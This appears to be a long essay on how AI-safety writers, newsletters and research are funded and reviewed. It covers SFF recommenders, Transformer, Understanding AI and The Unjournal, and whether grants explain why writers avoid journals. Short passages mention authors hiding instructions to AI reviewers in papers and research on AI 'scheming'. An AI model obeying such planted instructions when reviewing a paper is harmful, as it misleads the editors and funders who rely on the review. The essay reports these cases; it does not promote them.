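Mowshowitz was a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In 2025 his three-person Freedom track recommended $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. Few journalists have that much influence over the finances of the people they write about. He says he worked more than the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every exciting application.

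Mowshowitz declares his conflicts of interest in some detail. His favourite charity is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He told readers that he sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation, publishes on LessWrong and has long known everyone involved. The Freedom track supplied only $26,000 of the $1,311,000 that the SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2025. That is consistent with Mowshowitz recusing himself, but the SFF doesn't publish individual recommenders' figures.

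Cases without a formal conflict are harder to judge. Of the 2024 applications on which Mowshowitz had no conflict, he found the AI Futures Project's the easiest to support, and he has since reviewed its forecasts for his readers. He doesn't profit if the forecasts are good, but someone who has recommended a grant would naturally like it to succeed. A writer hoping for an SFF grant also has a reason not to criticise Mowshowitz too harshly, as he may evaluate the application.

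According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created the SFF largely so that he could tell people he didn't decide where his donations went, and stop worrying that they were talking to him for his money. The recommenders now have some of that problem instead.

### Transformer and Coefficient Giving

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, worked for *The Economist* and later ran communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He began Transformer while at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports reporting on AI. In the interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), he said he was both a grants director at Tarbell and its journalist in residence. Like Mowshowitz, he covered the field while helping to run a grant programme, though Tarbell's grants were for journalism.

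In *Introducing Transformer*, Hashim told readers that he believed AI needed regulation and that Open Philanthropy helped fund his job. He also said that everything was free to read because of Tarbell's support. Tarbell now publishes Transformer, and a small staff writes it for "decision makers" who want to anticipate what AI will do. By default, subscribers get two or three emails a week.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as the primary funder. The policy says funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence their content. Transformer must disclose the relationship in any story that reports on a funder or includes an interview with a member of its staff. It takes no advertising or sponsorship.

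Transformer's disclosure rule does not mention the many other groups that Coefficient Giving supports. A reader of an article about a think tank may not learn that Coefficient Giving funds both. A standard line at the end of each article would be enough, and less tedious than a disclosure at every mention. Transformer also discloses romantic and financial relationships but not friendships, which are common in such a small field.

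Transformer has a stricter rule about spouses' jobs than some newsletters that depend on subscribers. Its reporters may not directly cover an AI company that employs their spouse. Platformer, a technology newsletter with paying subscribers, opened a column in spring 2026 by disclosing that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, then discussed AI.

Transformer has the most formal correction policy of the three newsletters. It notes what it has corrected and when, except for trivial errors such as typos, and repeats significant corrections in the next email. Before criticising a person or company, it invites them to respond to the claims. The foundation's money pays for the time these procedures take.

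A funder can grant editorial independence more easily when it already agrees with the editor on what matters. Transformer asks freelancers for stories that are important and neglected, two of the three criteria Tegan McCaslin planned to use to choose her research projects. Coefficient Giving has little reason to suggest stories to an editor who already applies these criteria.

The funder could still put the publication in serious trouble by not renewing its support. Tarbell has other donors. The SFF recommended $783,000 for it in 2025, of which $200,000 depended on matching donations and $47,000 came from Mowshowitz's track. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) also lists the Future of Life Institute, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Scott Alexander's grant programme. Several of these donors would probably hear about a quarrel with Coefficient Giving and might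 take its side.

Aceso Under Glass' *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024) asked readers for money because the blogger's biggest grantmaker, Lightspeed, had closed and others were a poor fit for the next projects. One worry was that grantmakers would give less if readers gave more. Two grantmakers the blogger consulted thought reader donations would most likely have no effect on grants.

### Understanding AI and its subscribers

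Lee, a former reporter for *The Washington Post*, Vox and Ars Technica, has written Understanding AI full time since March 2023. He writes for readers who want to understand the main trends in AI but don't need every piece of news. He is unusually open about money. *Disclosure Statement* (Lee, 2026) lists his sources of income back to 2008, including about $1,100 from driving for Lyft in 2022. He has no outside donors or investors, and the newsletter has provided more than 90 per cent of his income since the start of 2024.

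Lee (2024), in *1,000 true fans*, thanked subscribers for making the newsletter financially viable. By the summer of 2026, when it had about 273,000 readers, he was less confident. In replies to readers on Understanding AI (2026), he explained that fewer than 1 per cent paid, many at a discount. The newsletter's revenue of less than $215,000 had to cover two salaries, and he thought both writers could earn significantly more elsewhere.

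Lee therefore started to sell advertising. One reader suggested consulting instead, but Lee said this would make it hard to stay independent of the companies he covers. Advertising could cause the same problem, so Understanding AI's *Our advertising principles* rules out ads from companies the newsletter is likely to write about, such as Anthropic and Nvidia. Sponsors cannot read stories before publication or advertise on stories about their own industry.

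Philanthropic money has also supported Understanding AI. Its second writer, Kai Williams, joined on a nine-month fellowship from Tarbell, a foundation-funded charity that also publishes Transformer. The newsletter's *Welcome Kai!* says that some of Tarbell's funders, including Open Philanthropy, believe AI poses an existential risk. Lee said he did not plan to change his coverage and did not expect existential risk to be a major focus of Williams's reporting. Lee's statement that he has no outside donors is accurate about his own income, but Tarbell supported half the newsletter's staff for a time.

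Lee's readers help him avoid technical mistakes. *7 charts that show why you should* (Lee, 2026) reports a March survey of his readers in which a quarter of respondents did technical work and 27 per cent were actively developing or deploying AI. Lee likes such readers because they complain when he gets the details wrong. However, only about one reader in 190 answered, and Lee published the results to attract advertisers, so his readers as a whole may be less expert. Complaints also arrive after publication, and Lee doesn't explain how he handles corrections in either his disclosure statement or his advertising rules.

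### What subscribers reward

If a serious mistake drove away a tenth of a newsletter's paying subscribers, Lee would lose up to $21,500 a year, which he and Williams would notice at once. Mowshowitz would lose some encouragement and a little money. Transformer has no subscription income to lose, but Coefficient Giving may remember the mistake when it next decides whether to renew its funding.

Subscribers therefore react to errors sooner than foundations do, but they may also cancel because an accurate article annoyed them or because they have heard nothing for a month. Most cannot check a technical claim themselves. Cancellations show that readers are disappointed, which is only loosely connected with whether the writing is correct.

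One of Lee's readers argued that subscriptions push writers to publish constantly, at the expense of quality. Platformer's writer has felt this pressure. He wrote in 2026 that an excellent tip had filled him with something close to dread, because his schedule left so little time to investigate it. But his subscribers were more patient than he had feared. When he told them in September 2025 that he wanted to write less and report more, they replied that they were paying for quality, not quantity. He has since loosened the schedule.

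The three AI newsletters don't fit the theory either. Mowshowitz needs subscribers least but publishes most often. *Notes on Patronage* says full-time patronage lets him publish five times a week, while Lee planned about one article a week, according to *About Timothy B. Lee*. Temperament probably matters too, since many people with a generous patron would write less.

Subscribers may have more influence on style and subject. Mowshowitz's subscribers get no extra articles for their money, so they presumably pay because they like his writing. For most newsletters, a familiar voice is one reason people renew, so a writer who suddenly changes style or subject risks losing subscribers. Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter* explains that its writer doesn't need the money, so he can write 4,000 words on whatever interests him, even if some readers leave. Lee takes a smaller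 risk by planning to keep writing about self-driving cars and robots, which he thinks are important, even though his survey found little interest in them.

### Can Transformer criticise its funder's field?

Soon after Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, Transformer ran an article by Celia Ford arguing that AI safety researchers had cut themselves off from academia and lost some of its checks. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes Coefficient Giving as perhaps the best-known funder linked to effective altruism and, in the same sentence, discloses that it is Transformer's primary funder. The article reports that Coefficient Giving had spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024, and describes a field in which funders and researchers often live and work together. It also mentions that a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving is married to a leading government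 AI safety official.

A funder that vetted Transformer's articles would probably have objected to some of this, so the article is good evidence that Transformer can publish some things that are uncomfortable for Coefficient Giving. But Ford mainly criticises the habits of a whole field, puts much of the blame on AI companies, and does not argue that any particular Coefficient Giving grant was a mistake. Investigating a large grant that failed would be a harder test of Transformer's independence.

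Many people in AI safety already accept parts of Ford's criticism. In the comments on Transformer, someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the field spends too little time checking its assumptions, while others found the article out of date or unbalanced. One critic cited the journalism fellowship run by Tarbell, Transformer's publisher, as evidence that AI safety does reach outsiders. Another commenter thought that such efforts mostly spread the field's own perspective. Both treated Tarbell as part of the field that Ford was criticising.

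One critical article is also weak evidence of what Transformer leaves out. A reporter who decides not to propose a story about Coefficient Giving leaves no record, and an editor may reject one for reasons unrelated to the funder. A better test would be to compare several years of Transformer's coverage of Coefficient Giving and the groups it supports with coverage of the same events by publications that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund. If those publications repeatedly reported failed grants that Transformer ignored, Transformer's promise of independence would look much weaker.

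## Criticism of missing peer review, and The Unjournal's answer

Academics who study AI safety also make the complaint in Transformer's article that the field lost some useful checks when it left academia. Independent writers have good answers to part of it, mostly that journals are slow and erratic. The Unjournal, a non-profit that pays experts to evaluate research in public, tries to provide the missing reviews without a journal.

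### Ahmed and colleagues on a self-reinforcing community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues made a detailed academic case in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They began work in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was spending heavily on AI safety. Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team started with the fund and also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. She has also interviewed people in the field and found most of them very earnest.

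The paper examines four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these support one another so closely that their participants now form a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Such a student could get advice, work and an audience without meeting anyone who doubts the community's premises.

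Ahmed complains that people post research on the forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. Later work can then rely on a mistake before a specialist sees it. Something like this happened with Cotra's forecast, whose median date spread much further than her warning about its weakest part.

The study describes how ideas spread, but it doesn't show that journal reviewers would have rejected any particular claim. Economists also share seminars, prizes and funders. Outside criticism that changes nothing would be a better sign of trouble, and the record on that is mixed. The AI Futures Project revised its model in response to criticism from titotal, who works outside AI, but the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest hardly changed the judges' views.

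Ahmed's own paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, which its editors discussed with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. One editor, Jenna Burrell, said the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, was a little proud of this "supportive" process, because many of the papers had struggled to get published. He said earlier reviewers had complained that the papers were too negative about the computing community or generalised too much. This process resembles what Ahmed criticises in AI safety, where sympathetic colleagues read one another's drafts. But if Metcalf is right about the earlier reviewers, ordinary peer review can also keep criticism of a field from being published.

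Ahmed told Hendrix that a philosopher had once asked her whether the AI safety community had anything like the disclosures on tobacco-funded research. She thought it had the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's connection with effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund's unnamed grantees partly support her view, but Epoch AI and Transformer both name their main funder.

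### Late feedback from similar people

Campos and Schiff's point about late feedback concerned funders, but it also applies to writers. An essay arguing that a treaty would prevent a catastrophe in 2040 may never be tested against events, so its author has to rely on other people's judgement. Campos and Schiff say those people have much in common. Much of their culture developed on LessWrong, around a core set of Yudkowsky's writings, and it favours explicit calculation. This has contributed to the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of the people at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a background in technical AI research, so some of their concepts might not fit real systems.

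Campos and Schiff acknowledge that the same culture also values inconvenient truths and sets high standards for argument. Its readers should be good at spotting a bad step in an argument, but they are less likely to question a premise they all accept.

Some forecasts are tested within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's tournament on existential risks, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. These were short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Their outcomes help show who forecasts well, but the tournament's best-known questions, about human extinction, will stay open for decades.

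Technical research on AI alignment also gets little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. One person did all the coding for this pilot, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure is also harsh, because a replication normally comes after the paper and so cannot be cited in it. Still, Navaie is right to treat verification as separate from peer review, since referees seldom repeat the work.

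### Shared offices and slow journals

In Transformer, Ford argued that shared funders, friends and offices can make a group mistake its common opinions for the truth. One independent researcher told her that hiring someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers relied on references for much the same reason.

The article's most concrete example of harm from missing peer review is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers ignore the established venues and then rediscover existing methods. A reviewer from the older field could have pointed to the earlier work. Strategy writers similarly risk repeating work from economics, history and the study of arms control.

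A group of researchers quoted in Transformer compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with research 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They thought the ape researchers were too ready to find what they hoped for, and that people who fear rogue AI may be too ready to find it. Most of the evidence on personal ties is weaker. Ford's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, and she reports no case in which a friendship suppressed a criticism.

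Researchers who avoid journals mainly object that review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Review in computer science can also be poor. It is hard, unpaid work, and overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, has published a statement condemning the practice.

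Machine learning researchers also post their papers online before review, and many of their colleagues have read the important ones by the time a conference accepts them. Independent writers can fairly say they follow the habits of the nearest academic discipline. But other researchers can often test a machine learning preprint by running its code, and many preprints later go through review. An essay on whether two governments would keep a treaty has no code to run, so it needs critical readers more.

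Researchers also avoid academic venues for reasons other than lack of time. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing there. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason comes close to describing insularity, and a faster journal would help only with being too busy.

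Work that isn't in journals is also harder for outsiders to find. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed only peer-reviewed research on AI safety and acknowledged that this excluded preprints, where much of the work first appears, and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. An official who reads such a survey for an overview of the field will miss most of the writers the Long-Term Future Fund supported.

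### Forum votes and LessWrong's annual review

Forum comments are quicker than journal reviews, and everyone can read them. Their weakness is that nobody has to write them. Hobbhahn's essay for the 2023 contest, for example, received only one comment.

Voting on a post takes less effort than reviewing it. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers vote posts up or down, and high scores keep a post visible for longer. Users who have received many upvotes have more voting power. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a well-argued comment that they think is wrong.

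Regular users may give a post a high score because they found it worth reading, without checking its calculations, and the extra voting power of established users favours work that appeals to the existing community. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. According to Transformer, new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This probably keeps out bad posts, but an economist with one good objection is unlikely to spend months qualifying to post it.

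LessWrong's annual review, which started in 2019, corrects for some of this by waiting until posts are at least about a year old. By then, a reader knows whether the idea was useful, whether a commenter found a serious fault and whether any short-term prediction came true. Users nominate posts that still seem valuable, write reviews of them and then vote from a limited budget, in which each additional vote for the same post uses more of the budget than the last. University departments make a similar judgement when they count citations, but few citations come with an explanation.

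However, a year is too short to test most claims about AI strategy. The voters also come from the same site that made the post popular, and a mistaken idea can influence them as much as a correct one. The review would probably catch a forecast that had visibly failed, but probably not an error like those in the timelines model behind AI 2027 unless someone had read the code.

### How The Unjournal works

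The economist David Reinstein founded and directs The Unjournal, which evaluates papers but does not accept or reject them. It looks for research that is already public, mostly in economics and other social sciences, so a paper can be evaluated even if its authors never submitted it anywhere. Its field specialists choose what to evaluate according to how much good the work could do. *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, The Unjournal's grant proposal to Coefficient Giving, says that The Unjournal has prioritised more than 250 papers in this way.

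Two experts usually evaluate each paper, and The Unjournal pays them $350 to $450 each. Each writes a report and gives the paper a percentile rating on several scales, with a range to show how sure they are of each rating. One scale covers reasoning transparency, which Open Philanthropy asked of its own authors. The experts also say what tier of journal the paper belongs in. They can sign their reports or remain anonymous. The Unjournal asks anonymous evaluators how long they have worked in the field and how many papers they have reviewed. The paper's authors can reply, and The Unjournal publishes the reply alongside the reports.

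An evaluation costs about $1,700, including management, overheads and incentives for authors. That is 4 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, so a funder could afford to have each grantee's main piece of work evaluated.

The Unjournal chooses the evaluators itself, so its evaluations are more independent than the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned for its staff's reports. Epoch AI has published a review of GATE, its model of how AI affects economic growth, on its own website. The reviewer, economist Ben Golub, called the model "an impressive achievement". He may well be right, but a reader cannot tell whether Epoch would have published a damning review.

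But The Unjournal depends on some of the same funders as the writers. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported it, and its application to Coefficient Giving listed a budget of between $40,000 and $700,000. The managers who choose the papers and summarise the reports have more reason to please these funders than an evaluator hired for a single paper, who has little.

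### From selection to the authors' reply

One of the first papers The Unjournal evaluated was "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The objection to explosive growth that Davidson had to answer comes from this paper. Reinstein selected it because it deals with how AI might change growth and under what conditions growth could explode.

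He recruited two evaluators, who reported in March 2023. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave the paper 80 out of 100 overall and 4 out of 5 for journal tier. He admired it but thought its treatment of saving needed strengthening. Saving matters because it helps determine how many machines there are in an economy where machines do most of the work. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, gave the paper 92 and 5. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which collects the results, he called it the best economics paper published so far on what may be the most important subject in history. Trammell is the Oxford researcher whose reference helped Nuño Sempere get his Long-Term Future Fund grant, so even a body that searches for evaluators can end up choosing someone these writers already know.

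Reinstein (2023) records in *Evaluation summary and metrics* that the authors replied. Their reply, *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, refers to later research by Aghion and four other economists on falling growth and rising rents. A grantmaker with no training in economics can now find two signed verdicts, a specific weakness and the authors' answer in one place, which a journal rarely offers. But the evaluation could not improve the paper, which had already appeared in a University of Chicago Press volume in 2019. It was also an easy case, because few people doubted the quality of a paper by three well-known economists.

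The Unjournal later evaluated a paper closer to AI strategy. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a survey that asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. Fifty-one replied, and nearly all the proposed practices had broad support. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) praised the paper but warned that safety-minded people were probably over-represented, and that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from putting it into effect.

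The evaluation also questioned the paper's conclusion that the companies needed to improve their risk management. The survey asked what companies should do, so it could not show how far they fell short. A good referee catches this sort of overstatement before publication. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) rightly disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

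By then the survey was two years old, and few people seem to have noticed the evaluation. The EA Forum post announcing it, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025), has a score of 9 in an archived copy. Careful criticism of a survey's sample is useful but dull, and forum voters tend not to reward it.

### Has an evaluation changed anything?

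The Unjournal had published 37 sets of evaluations by June 2025. In its proposal to Coefficient Giving, it reports more than 55 sets, containing over 100 individual evaluations. Only some of them concern AI.

The Unjournal has tried to find out whether its evaluations improve papers. In August 2024 it evaluated the Forecasting Research Institute's paper on its existential-risk tournament, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* published a revised version in 2025. Reinstein asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the versions. The result, *Unjournal Evaluator Suggestions vs. Paper Revisions*, found that the authors had at least partly addressed 3 of the evaluators' 10 suggestions. They had made their data easier to access, compared their method with an established one and acknowledged that people find it hard to abandon a forecast they have made publicly. They had not added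 the statistical tests that the evaluators wanted.

Claude put the chance that the evaluation had materially influenced any revision at 20 to 35 per cent. The journal had accepted the paper only about three months after the evaluation appeared, and its own reviewers had probably asked for similar changes. Claude also gave a 35 to 50 per cent chance that the evaluation had caused one particular change. The two estimates are slightly inconsistent, because the chance of influencing any revision cannot be lower than the chance of causing a specific one, unless "materially" excludes smaller changes. The authors could settle the matter, but they had not replied to the evaluation in writing, although Reinstein has publicly invited them to.

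The same comparison suggests that journal publication made the paper less informative in some ways. The 2023 version covers why about a third of participants dropped out, how unreliable people's estimates of very small probabilities are, and how to elicit better ones. The journal version has much less about the dropouts and almost nothing about small probabilities, probably to save space. The 2023 version is therefore worth reading for anyone who wants to use the tournament's extinction figures, even though no journal had reviewed it.

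There is less evidence that the evaluations affect funding decisions. The Unjournal tells Coefficient Giving that people at Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the AI Futures Project and other organisations have expressed interest in its work on AI reviewers, but it does not name a grant that anyone made, refused or changed because of an evaluation. Funders may have read the reports without saying so, but The Unjournal ought to collect examples if it wants money for improving decisions.

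Speed is part of the difficulty. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026) considered evaluating an argument by Toby Ord about how much AI companies gain from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. The team asked whether it was already too late, and faced other questions, most of which journals settled long ago by accepting delay. It could check only Ord's calculations or review all the evidence, and it could produce full ratings or a quick forum post. It also had to decide whether to involve Ord, who could correct misunderstandings early, or keep him at a distance to protect its independence.

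### AI reviewers

AI could make reviews much faster and cheaper. The Unjournal estimates that an evaluation might cost about $400 instead of $1,700 if AI replaced some of the human work while people still chose the papers and supervised. To test this, it had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro rate 55 papers that at least two human experts had already evaluated. The correlation between the AI and human ratings was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the scale. At 0.5, the AI's ratings account for a quarter of the variation in the human ones. Experts also disagree with one another, so this figure is hard to interpret without the correlation between two human evaluators of the same paper.

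On a study of the benefits and dangers of scientific progress, the AI raised, at least in part, all three of the main criticisms on which the human evaluators had agreed. On a study of child development, it raised only 40 per cent of the main criticisms, because it concentrated on general statistical methods while the experts questioned whether a particular test worked in India. Most AI strategy writing depends on this kind of specialised knowledge, such as how an export control works in practice.

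These percentages are unreliable because another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, did the matching. In a forecasting paper, a human evaluator found an error in converting units, while the AI reviewer objected to the wording of a related question, a problem the authors had already admitted. GPT-5 Pro counted this as 90 per cent agreement. On a paper about forest regrowth, it credited the AI with 88 per cent of the human criticisms, although the AI placed the paper in the 87th percentile and the experts placed it in the 50th. The Unjournal reports these problems openly and wants to pay people to check the matches. Newer models probably review better than GPT-5.2 Pro did, but they will need the same kind of test.

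*Just Ask the Model*, a 2026 paper from the same project, examines how well a leading model can review research from a single prompt, without special software. It argues that funders and editors need to know when such reviews are unstable, biased or easy to manipulate. ICML has already had to ban authors from hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

One of the AI review tools that *Just Ask the Model* describes costs about $4 a paper, so an independent writer could afford to check every essay before posting it, correcting arithmetic errors and adding missing caveats. Writers could also keep revising until the tool reported no more problems, so a funder should give more weight to a review it had ordered itself.

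## Whether the money explains the choice of venue

An open-ended grant lets a writer ignore journals and write for funders, officials or AI companies, and many writers with such grants have done so. The grants may have made this choice possible without being the reason for it. Researchers who explain why they avoid journals seldom mention who pays them.

### David Krueger's advice to funders

Transformer lists the reasons David Krueger heard from safety researchers outside universities, and none is about money. They said they already had enough contacts, did not know how to write papers, and lacked the time and the will. Krueger described his 2023 post as a stylised account of a few conversations, so it shows that people give these reasons but not how common they are.

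Krueger still thought money could change the researchers' minds. He concluded that they had an incentive problem and that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can find and follow. If grantees would write papers when funders asked, then open-ended grants are part of the explanation, because they give reluctant researchers no reason to change. One reader objected that you can get people to do anything by making their funding depend on it. Thousands of academics already have funding that depends on papers, and the reader doubted that another dozen would make much difference.

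Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers have to ask the researcher about the work and nobody more skilled can easily show that it is wrong. Other commenters found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to the AI Alignment Forum. Krueger's explanation fits private memos better than forum posts. The commenters added that a researcher who posts only on a forum may lose credit for an idea to somebody who turns it into a paper.

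### A full-time writer with no papers

In the same discussion, a writer who draws on neuroscience and had worked full time on AI alignment for two years defended having written no peer-reviewed papers about it. The writer said the decision was not even close. For some people and projects, the writer argued, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the amount of real research they did, and the loss would be greater if it changed which questions they chose.

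The writer also claimed to reach neuroscientists well enough without journals, and thought far more of them knew the ideas than if the same effort had gone into papers. Researchers who had published in journals sometimes remarked that the writer might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their work in detail.

Another commenter, who publishes both in journals and on forums, thought this was the wrong calculation because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only the effects on themselves will publish too little. The commenter added that reviewers would quickly demolish some forum research for repeating work its author has never heard of. The full-time writer had a doctorate and was unusually active in approaching outsiders, unlike most people on the forums. The commenter recommended starting with preprints, which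 bring many of the benefits of publication without the effort of review.

Another person showed LessWrong articles to people who work in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the work was right.

Philanthropic funding changes the penalty for not writing a paper, though a paper still takes as long to write. A junior lecturer who published nothing for two years would probably have to explain it to a committee, while a writer whose income does not depend on papers can decide each time whether a journal is worth the effort.

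### Slow journals and missing journals

Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." That reasoning applies to long essays as well as papers, so it cannot fully explain why people choose essays.

Adam Gleave, the former LTFF manager who founded the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers have less reason to submit a paper to a conference if their reputation depends mostly on attention on Twitter. He was describing machine learning in general, including people on university and company salaries. If these researchers too are losing interest in formal publication, philanthropic grants cannot be the main cause.

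The shortage of suitable journals is easier to demonstrate for technical alignment research than for strategy. The organisers of a new journal announced in *An Alignment Journal* that existing venues served foundational alignment research badly. They planned to pay reviewers, publish their names and have them write a summary of each paper. A second post, also called *An Alignment Journal*, says that workshops are expensive to attend, filter work poorly and don't produce a formal publication, and that on forums often only the most popular work gets a deep review from experts. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the journal started with eight senior editors and planned to accept submissions from everyone in October 2026.

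A strategy writer may still have trouble finding an editor, because one essay can combine chip production, economics and diplomacy. But AI Impacts placed its surveys in a journal, so the difficulty depends on the piece. Reducing Suffering's *Is It Better to Blog or Formally Publish* includes the view that academics do the best work on questions that suit them, such as metaethics, while the most advanced work on other questions is done outside universities. The essay itself favours formal publication for anyone with enough time and ambition.

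### Where the readers are

A post on the EA Forum urged more people to publish in academic form, because researchers look for earlier work in academic databases and will miss anything published only on a website. One commenter replied that almost nobody reads most academic papers, and that a careful forum post probably gets ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort. Another estimated that a peer-reviewed paper gets about 30 citations on average, and hundreds or thousands of readers. Both may be right, since a few famous papers can raise the average even if most papers have few readers.

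The most informative reply about reaching decision-makers came from someone who used to write evidence summaries for governments and industry. Those summaries relied on academic databases, largely left out unpublished work and, as far as the commenter could recall, never included a forum post. A writer who gives up journals to reach officials may therefore lose one way of reaching them.

The same commenter proposed testing this by showing policy-makers similar content as a preprint and as a forum post, and comparing their ratings. The experiment would be cheap, and funders who pay for so much online writing have good reason to run it.

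If the intended readers are other alignment researchers, a forum makes more sense. The team behind the AI Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier it might have invested in a journal or a conference. It chose a website to help researchers work together, because it expected faster and more thorough peer review there.

### Writers who were already blogging

John Wentworth was posting on the AI Alignment Forum before the LTFF paid him, and Daniel Kokotajlo published his 2021 forecast as a blog post years before he founded the AI Futures Project. The economist Robin Hanson is an even clearer case, because he had an academic career and still wrote about 3,000 blog posts, as well as roughly 100 academic publications and two books. One LessWrong commenter thought the posts were obviously his biggest contribution, because hardly anyone Hanson had influenced could name his first paper on prediction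 markets. Hanson himself has warned that amateurs lose their early lead over academics because they choose easier methods and rely on agreement within a small group of enthusiasts.

Grants could still have changed where AI strategy work appears without changing where any individual writer publishes. Suppose five people write about AI strategy for journals and five write on blogs, and the bloggers will have to take programming jobs unless somebody supports them. If a fund supports all five bloggers, they will make up half the field's writers, whereas without the fund nearly all the writing would be in journals. This kind of effect seems more plausible than that grants drew many authors away from journals, given how often funders chose people whose writing they already knew.

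### Money and preprints across the field

In 2026 a LessWrong writer compared funding with publications across AI safety. The study covers January 2005 to June 2026 and lists 323 events, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, involving 129 people and organisations. The writer sorted them into 18 research directions and separately counted preprints by keyword for 23 topics. The 79 grants with known amounts totalled $763.6 million, including government programmes.

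For each topic, the writer calculated how many preprints its grants would produce at the field's average rate and compared this with the actual number. For example, if the field produces ten preprints per million dollars, a topic with $2 million in grants should have 20. Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. Governance had fewer than expected, and the writer concluded that its funding had outpaced its publications.

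Governance funding certainly grew quickly. The study puts it at $0.4 million in 2018, $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase in five years. However, these figures seem to leave out the largest early grant, the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant averages $11 million a year, more than the study's total for 2020 or 2021. Including it would make the increase after 2019 much smaller.

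One would expect this result whether or not grants had drawn governance writers away from academic publishing. A grantee who wrote 20 briefings for officials and no preprints would add money but no preprints to the comparison, as would a grantee who wrote nothing. Articles in law or politics journals would also be missing unless they were posted as preprints too.

Even with a perfect count, the order of events could be explained in several ways. Research takes time, so grants made in 2023 might lead to papers in 2025 even if every grantee wrote only for journals. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made both funders and researchers more interested in governance, and either group could have responded without the other. In interpretability, AI companies employ many of the researchers, and the study's grant totals leave out their salaries, which probably explains much of the 37-fold gap.

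The study also does not list recipients separately, so nobody can use its data to compare where a writer published before and after a grant. It describes its causal explanations as interpretation and its keyword counts as rough.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued in a series of EA Forum posts that funders had paid for too much research and too little persuasion. The posts included an estimate that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

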